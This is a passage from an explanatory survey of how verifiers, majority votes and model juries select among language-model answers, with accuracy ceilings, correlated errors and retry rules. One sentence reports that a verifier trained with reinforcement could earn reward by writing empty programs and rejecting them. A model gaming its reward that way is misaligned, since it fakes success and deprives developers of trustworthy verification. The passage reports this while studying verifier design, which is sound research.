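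Human experts graded those proofs, so the result does not depend on the system's own verifier. It shows that a very capable system can include written criticism, but the method also uses thousands of analyses to rank the proofs. Shao and colleagues do not report a version that ranks and rewrites proofs without seeing the criticism, so the criticism's separate contribution is unknown here too.

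## When every candidate is wrong

A majority vote can be wrong for two reasons. The right answer may be among the candidates but get too few votes, as in Tim's problem, where 42 beat 34 by four votes to three. Or no candidate may have the right answer. If all eight attempts had missed the word "each", even an oracle could not have returned $34. The most a verifier can do then is reject all eight, so that the system can try something else or decline to answer.

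### How often the right answer is missing

Ma and Zhang measured this on their 150 competition problems, with 16 responses per problem from each of three models. Majority voting was right in 78.4% of cases, while at least one response was right in 87.7%. A perfect selector would therefore have gained 9.3 points over majority voting, but it would still have failed in the other 12.3% of cases, where every response was wrong. When the majority vote was wrong, the right answer was among the responses only 43% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for that figure is wide, from 32% to 56%, because the wrong votes involve only 57 different questions.

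Right answers can be missing from the candidates more often outside mathematics. In *Best-of-Evidence*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-30B answer questions about medical images 16 times each. On four benchmarks, between 61.5% and 82.1% of the questions got at least one right answer. One benchmark, MedXpertQA-MM, offers five options per question, so 16 random guesses would include the right one about 97% of the time. The model's 16 answers included it for only 64.7% of the questions, so the model often kept choosing the same wrong options.

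An average success rate can hide problems that a model almost never solves. According to Iyengar, Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27% on 128 MATH problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would include a right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

### Getting new answers

When every candidate is wrong, a system needs new responses. Ma and Zhang sampled eight responses for each problem when they tested overturning votes. The table shows what happened to wrong votes when at least five of the eight had to agree.

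| Result of the eight new responses | Same model, more reasoning | Executed programs | More accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a different answer | 4.5% | 19.9% | 41.1% |
| Agreed on the original wrong answer | 30.8% | 10.6% | 16.5% |
| Had no sufficient agreement | 59.9% | 40.4% | 37.7% |
| Included too few usable answers | 4.8% | 29.1% | 4.7% |

Some replacement answers were also wrong. Programs changed about 20% of the wrong votes but corrected only about 13%. Over all cases, accuracy rose by 0.7 points with more reasoning, 2.2 with programs and an average of 8.6 with a more accurate model. The last figure is not strictly comparable, because no more accurate model was available for the best of the three models. Requiring all eight responses to agree cut the more accurate model's rescues from 9.04 to 0.52 per 100 cases.

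When the vote was wrong, new responses from the same model usually didn't settle on any answer, so disagreement among them is a useful warning. But they can also confirm a wrong vote. Across all votes, right and wrong, they confirmed 76.5%, and the figures imply that about 9% of these confirmed answers were wrong.

A smaller test suggests that running the programs matters. Ma and Zhang had GPT-OSS-20B write one set of programs, then compared running them with asking the model to predict their outputs. The predicted outputs never changed an answer. Running the programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, but it changed the answers to only five questions.

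Ma and Zhang do not report how many corrections were answers that none of the original 16 responses had reached. Some of the gains may come from right answers that were among the 16 but lost the vote.

### Why agreement can mislead

Garg and colleagues had Qwen3-8B attempt each problem 16 times. Its wrong answers varied on problems of moderate difficulty, but on problems it never solved, it kept giving the same wrong answer. Majority voting would then return that wrong answer with the kind of strong agreement expected on an easy problem. They show this pattern in a graph but don't report how often it occurs.

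Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often wrong answers match. If n candidates are wrong and nₐ of them give the answer a, the probability that two randomly chosen wrong candidates give the same answer is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

In Tim's problem, four wrong candidates answer 42 and one answers 30, so C = (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4) = 0.6. Althoubi calculated this index for Qwen3-8B from eight answers per problem, with the model's reasoning mode on and off.

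| Benchmark | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| AIME | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.77 | 0.65 |

GPQA questions have four options, so the index would be 0.33 if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong ones. Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons, which covered five benchmarks and two model sizes. It also cut the average share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right from 36.9% to 13.6%. Reasoning therefore leaves fewer mistakes for a verifier to catch, but the remaining ones are more alike and harder for a vote to correct.

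On AIME, only about a quarter of the pairs of wrong answers matched, which is less repetition than the Cerebras graph suggests. Both results can be right, because Althoubi's average includes every problem with at least two wrong answers, even problems the model often solves. Repetition could be much higher on problems the model never solves.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 runs on GPQA that several people carried out separately. In 28% of cases, every person's runs agreed strongly on a wrong answer, so these errors were not just bad luck in one set of samples. A few of the questions seemed ambiguous or had a wrong answer key, so the model may have been right on those. On AIME, confident errors often had no single repeated answer.

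### What the Cerebras verifier can detect

A verifier can catch a repeated mistake because it reads the solutions instead of counting the answers. Garg and colleagues write that their verifier can do this even when both candidates are "identically flawed". Their evidence is that, over the course of training, the verifier improved on held-out pairs in which both responses were wrong.

The paper does not quantify this improvement in the text, and it gives no false-accept rate for pairs in which both responses are wrong. The retry rule depends on that rate because if the verifier accepts either response, the system stops and returns a wrong answer.

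They also don't separate identical wrong answers from different ones, though different ones may be easier to detect. If two candidates answer 42 and 30, at least one must be wrong, and the verifier can look for the step where they diverge. It has no such clue if both answer 42. The Cerebras verifier also started as a copy of Qwen3-8B, the model that wrote the solutions, so it may make the same mistake when it works through the problem.

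The difficulty filters described earlier probably left few problems in the training data that the generator can never solve. Most pairs with two wrong responses therefore probably come from problems that a model like Qwen3-8B sometimes solves. The held-out pairs come from the same data, so they have the same limitation.

A direct test would use problems that Qwen3-8B gets wrong on every one of, say, 64 attempts but that a stronger model solves. The stronger model's success would confirm the answer key. Any answer the retry rule returned on these problems would be a false acceptance, so ideally it would return none.

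### The ceiling on accuracy

Iyengar derived a formula for how false acceptances limit accuracy. For one generator and one problem, the probability of returning a right answer from N samples is

S_N = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The terms are:

- p, the probability that a sample is right
- τ, the verifier's true-accept rate
- f, its false-accept rate
- a = τp, the probability that a sample is right and the verifier accepts it
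- s = a + f(1 − p), the probability that the verifier accepts a sample, right or wrong

The formula assumes the system returns a random accepted candidate. Stopping at the first accepted candidate gives the same success rate. If the verifier accepts nothing, the system returns no answer, which counts as a failure.

The factor 1 − (1 − s)^N is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one candidate. The factor a/s is the share of accepted candidates that are right. More sampling does not change this share, so accuracy cannot exceed a/s.

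Suppose 30% of samples are right, the true-accept rate is 0.9 and the false-accept rate is 0.2. Then a is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, s is 0.27 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, and the ceiling is 0.27/0.41, or about 66%.

| Samples | Coverage | Returns a right answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 14% | 59% |
| 2 | 51% | 43% | 22% | 35% |
| 4 | 76% | 58% | 30% | 12% |
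| 8 | 94% | 65% | 34% | 1% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 66% | 34% | 0% |

With 16 samples, at least one candidate is almost always right, but the system still returns a wrong one a third of the time. The ceiling depends on the likelihood ratio from the rule for overturning votes. The odds that an accepted candidate is right are (0.3/0.7) × (0.9/0.2), or 1.93, which is the same probability of 66%. Raising the true-accept rate to 1 would lift the ceiling only to 68%, while lowering the false-accept rate to 0.05 would lift it to 89%.

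Graded ratings can change the accuracy ceiling. Iyengar shows that if the system returns the highest-rated candidate, accuracy in large samples depends on how often the candidates with the very highest ratings are correct. A verifier whose top ratings are especially reliable can push accuracy above 66%, but one that gives its highest ratings to convincing mistakes will do worse.

If the generator cannot solve the problem, a and the ceiling are both zero, and any answer the system returns is wrong. With a false-accept rate of 0.2, the verifier rejects all eight independent wrong candidates with probability 0.8⁸, or 17%, so the system returns a wrong answer 83% of the time. To keep that figure below 10% over eight tries, the false-accept rate would have to be at most 1.3%.

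This calculation changes if all eight candidates make the same mistake and the verifier always reaches the same verdict on it. The eight tries then amount to one, so the chance of a false acceptance falls from 83% to 20%. But if the verifier accepts the mistake once, it accepts it every time, so checking again cannot reveal the error. Real verifiers fall somewhere between this case and fully independent verdicts.

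### When more judges do not help

A majority of several judges is more reliable than one judge if their mistakes are independent. Iyengar models correlated mistakes by giving each candidate its own probability q that a randomly chosen judge accepts it. A majority of nine judges accepts a wrong candidate only 5% of the time if its q is 0.25, but 95% of the time if its q is 0.75. Adding judges therefore makes the majority less likely to accept a wrong candidate when its q is below 0.5, but more likely when its q is above 0.5.

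This is why extra judges barely helped on MATH-500, where a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one judge with a majority of nine raised the true-accept rate from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the false-accept rate from 50.7% to 53.4%. The likelihood ratio fell slightly, from 1.84 to 1.79. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, although its average barely changed.

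On GPQA, a majority vote of nine judges accepted 25% fewer wrong answers and 7% more right ones than a single judge, and the average ceiling rose from 56.9% to 63.8%. Adding judges lowers the ceiling whenever it increases acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than acceptance of right ones. A developer can check for this on a small set of problems with known answers.

Asking the same model again helps even less. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) reports 174,384 votes from 28 language models on whether claims, math solutions, programs and answers were correct. It estimates how strongly the models' underlying tendencies to err were correlated. For repeated samples from one model, the median correlation was 1.00, and a majority vote of three such samples was hardly better than a single sample. For openly available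 models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.6.

They also give a formula for the error that remains with an unlimited number of equally good judges. If each judge is right with probability r and the correlation is ρ, the majority's error rate is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(r) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For judges that are right about 80% of wrong candidates, with a correlation of 0.6, the false-accept rate falls only from 20% to 14%. Over eight independent wrong candidates, the chance of returning one would still be 70%.

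Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, took a different approach, with models that solve each problem themselves without seeing the candidates. Four models from different companies then vote. This avoids the risk that a convincing solution will mislead a judge, but all four can still make the same mistake. If e is the average probability that all M models are wrong, and a wrong model gives the most tempting wrong answer with probability t, all of them agree on that answer with probability

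e × t^M

Suppose each of four models is wrong 30% of the time and t is 0.5. If their errors were independent, all four would give the same wrong answer in 0.05% of cases. With an error correlation of 0.47, which Liu measured between models from different families, Liu's formula gives 0.7%, about 14 times as much.

In the experiments, all four models gave the same wrong answer on 0% of AIME problems, 0.4% of MATH-500, 3.0% of GPQA and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro, a broad test with up to ten options per question. In some of the GPQA cases, every model applied the same textbook convention, such as reporting a quantity in its usual unit. The panel's accuracy on GPQA was 36.9%, which is low for models of this strength, so the exact rates may not apply to better settings.

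### Training on problems with no right answer

Training a verifier to reject every candidate seems to need examples in which every candidate is wrong. These examples have drawbacks, and designers have handled them differently.

Shi and Jin left problems with only wrong or only right solutions out of Heimdall's training data, so that it would not learn to judge difficulty instead of correctness. Heimdall was more accurate on AIME 2024 with both filters than without them, and the gap grew during training. They did not test the filters separately, so the benefit of removing problems with only wrong solutions is unknown. AIME 2024 is also a poor test of how that filter affects accuracy on problems the generator cannot solve, since the generator can solve most of that exam.

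The filter discards information needed for calibration. Suppose a verifier is 4.5 times as likely to accept a right solution as a wrong one. On a problem where 30% of solutions are right, an accepted solution has a 66% chance of being right. On a problem where only 2% are right, the chance is about 8%. A verifier that ignores difficulty can still rank solutions to one problem, but it will be overconfident on hard problems, where its rejections matter most for a retry rule. The ideal verifier would base its confidence on the problem's difficulty as well as the errors it finds.

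Another reason to be careful with problems that a model never solves is that their answer keys may be wrong. Shi and Jin used Heimdall to check the synthetic problems in NuminaMath and concluded that nearly half of the data was flawed. If the answer key is wrong, a model can solve the problem every time and still be marked wrong. Training on such a problem would teach the verifier to reject good solutions.

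Singh and colleagues excluded pairs with two wrong solutions from V1-PairRL to keep the model from earning reward by writing empty programs and rejecting them. Every training pair therefore contains at least one correct solution, so the verifier may learn that an error in one solution means the other is correct. If it does, it will accept a wrong solution whenever it finds an error in the one paired with it.

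A separate verifier does not create the incentive to write empty programs, because its rewards do not affect the generator. Garg and colleagues could therefore include pairs with two wrong responses. Unlike V1's verifier, theirs is trained to reject both, but the difficulty filters limit this training on the hardest problems. It could be extended by adding problems that the generator never solves but a stronger model does. The stronger model's success would be evidence that the answer key is correct, and including enough right solutions to similarly hard problems would keep the verifier from learning to reject every solution to a hard problem.

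### After the verifier rejects both candidates

When both ratings are low, the system can sample again, switch to another model or tool, run a more reliable check, or decline to answer. The Cerebras retry rule samples again from the same generator, up to its limit. This works well if the earlier samples were unlucky, but each rejection is further evidence that the generator cannot solve the problem.

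Suppose a generator has a 60% chance per attempt of solving each problem in one half of a set and never solves any in the other half. As in the earlier example, 30% of its samples are right on average, and the verifier has a true-accept rate of 0.9 and a false-accept rate of 0.2. The table assumes that the verifier's verdicts are independent.

| Rejections so far | Chance that the generator can solve the problem | Chance that the next candidate is right if accepted |
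|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 66% |
| 2 | 18% | 36% |
| 4 | 5% | 12% |

After two rejections, the next candidate the verifier accepts is more likely to be wrong than right. The verifier rates each new pair without considering the earlier rejections, because its prompt contains only the problem and the two new candidates. A better retry rule would require a higher rating after each rejection, or end the retries early. Garg and colleagues do not describe such a rule.

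Further sampling can help only a little even with a reliable verifier. In Iyengar's CodeContests simulation, the public tests rarely accepted wrong programs. But shifting the budget saved by early stopping to unsolved problems raised success by an average of only 0.56 points over a fixed plan with the same total budget.

Switching models helps only if the new model can solve problems the old one can't. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the rates at which Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B solved individual MATH problems. If their failures had been independent, mixing the two would have added 5 points, but it added only 1.6. All 175 systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified failed on the same 26 of its 500 software issues.

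Giving the generator new tools does not always help either. In *Selecting or Solving?*, letting it zoom in, crop images and retrieve more video frames did not increase the share of questions with at least one right candidate. When reading the candidates does not improve the verifier's accuracy, the study recommends having the verifier answer the question directly. This is more accurate in such cases and takes less compute because the verifier has less to read.

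In the study by Agrawal and colleagues, a strong judge was good at recognizing when the right answer was missing. On JEEBench, GPT-OSS-120B in free form declined to pick any candidate in 68.4% of the cases where the samples disagreed. Only 6.1% of the cases it declined had a right candidate. When it did pick one, it was right 98.1% of the time. When it declined, Agrawal and colleagues returned the majority answer, which was nearly always wrong. A natural next step would be to ask the judge for its own answer, since it is much stronger than the generators and may have been able to solve many of these problems.

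The judge checked only problems on which the samples disagreed, so it missed the unanimous answers, 46% of which were wrong on JEEBench. Liu also escalates on disagreement, starting with two models and adding two more if their answers differ. On AIME 2024, this matched the full panel's 70.0% accuracy with an average of 3.2 model calls instead of four. Neither system would escalate a mistake on which the first answers agree. A verifier that also checks unanimous answers could, but it would have to check many easy problems too.

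If no better model or tool is available, the system can decline to answer, for example when different models disagree. When Liu's panel answered only if all four models agreed, it answered 85% of MATH-500 and was right on 99.5% of those answers. Its unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro, and a stricter voting rule could not improve these results because the panel already required all four models to agree.

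Whether declining is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, as in the two-threshold policy. Most benchmarks count wrong answers and missing answers equally as failures, which makes caution look harmful. In Iyengar's data from SWE-bench Verified, an agent with one attempt per issue resolved 32.5% of the issues when it submitted every attempt, and 25.1% when it submitted only those that a language-model verifier scored at least 0.5. The rate fell because the verifier rejected some correct fixes. These rates don't include the benefit of keeping faulty fixes out of the code. To judge a system that can decline, a developer needs to know both how many problems it answers and how often those answers are right.
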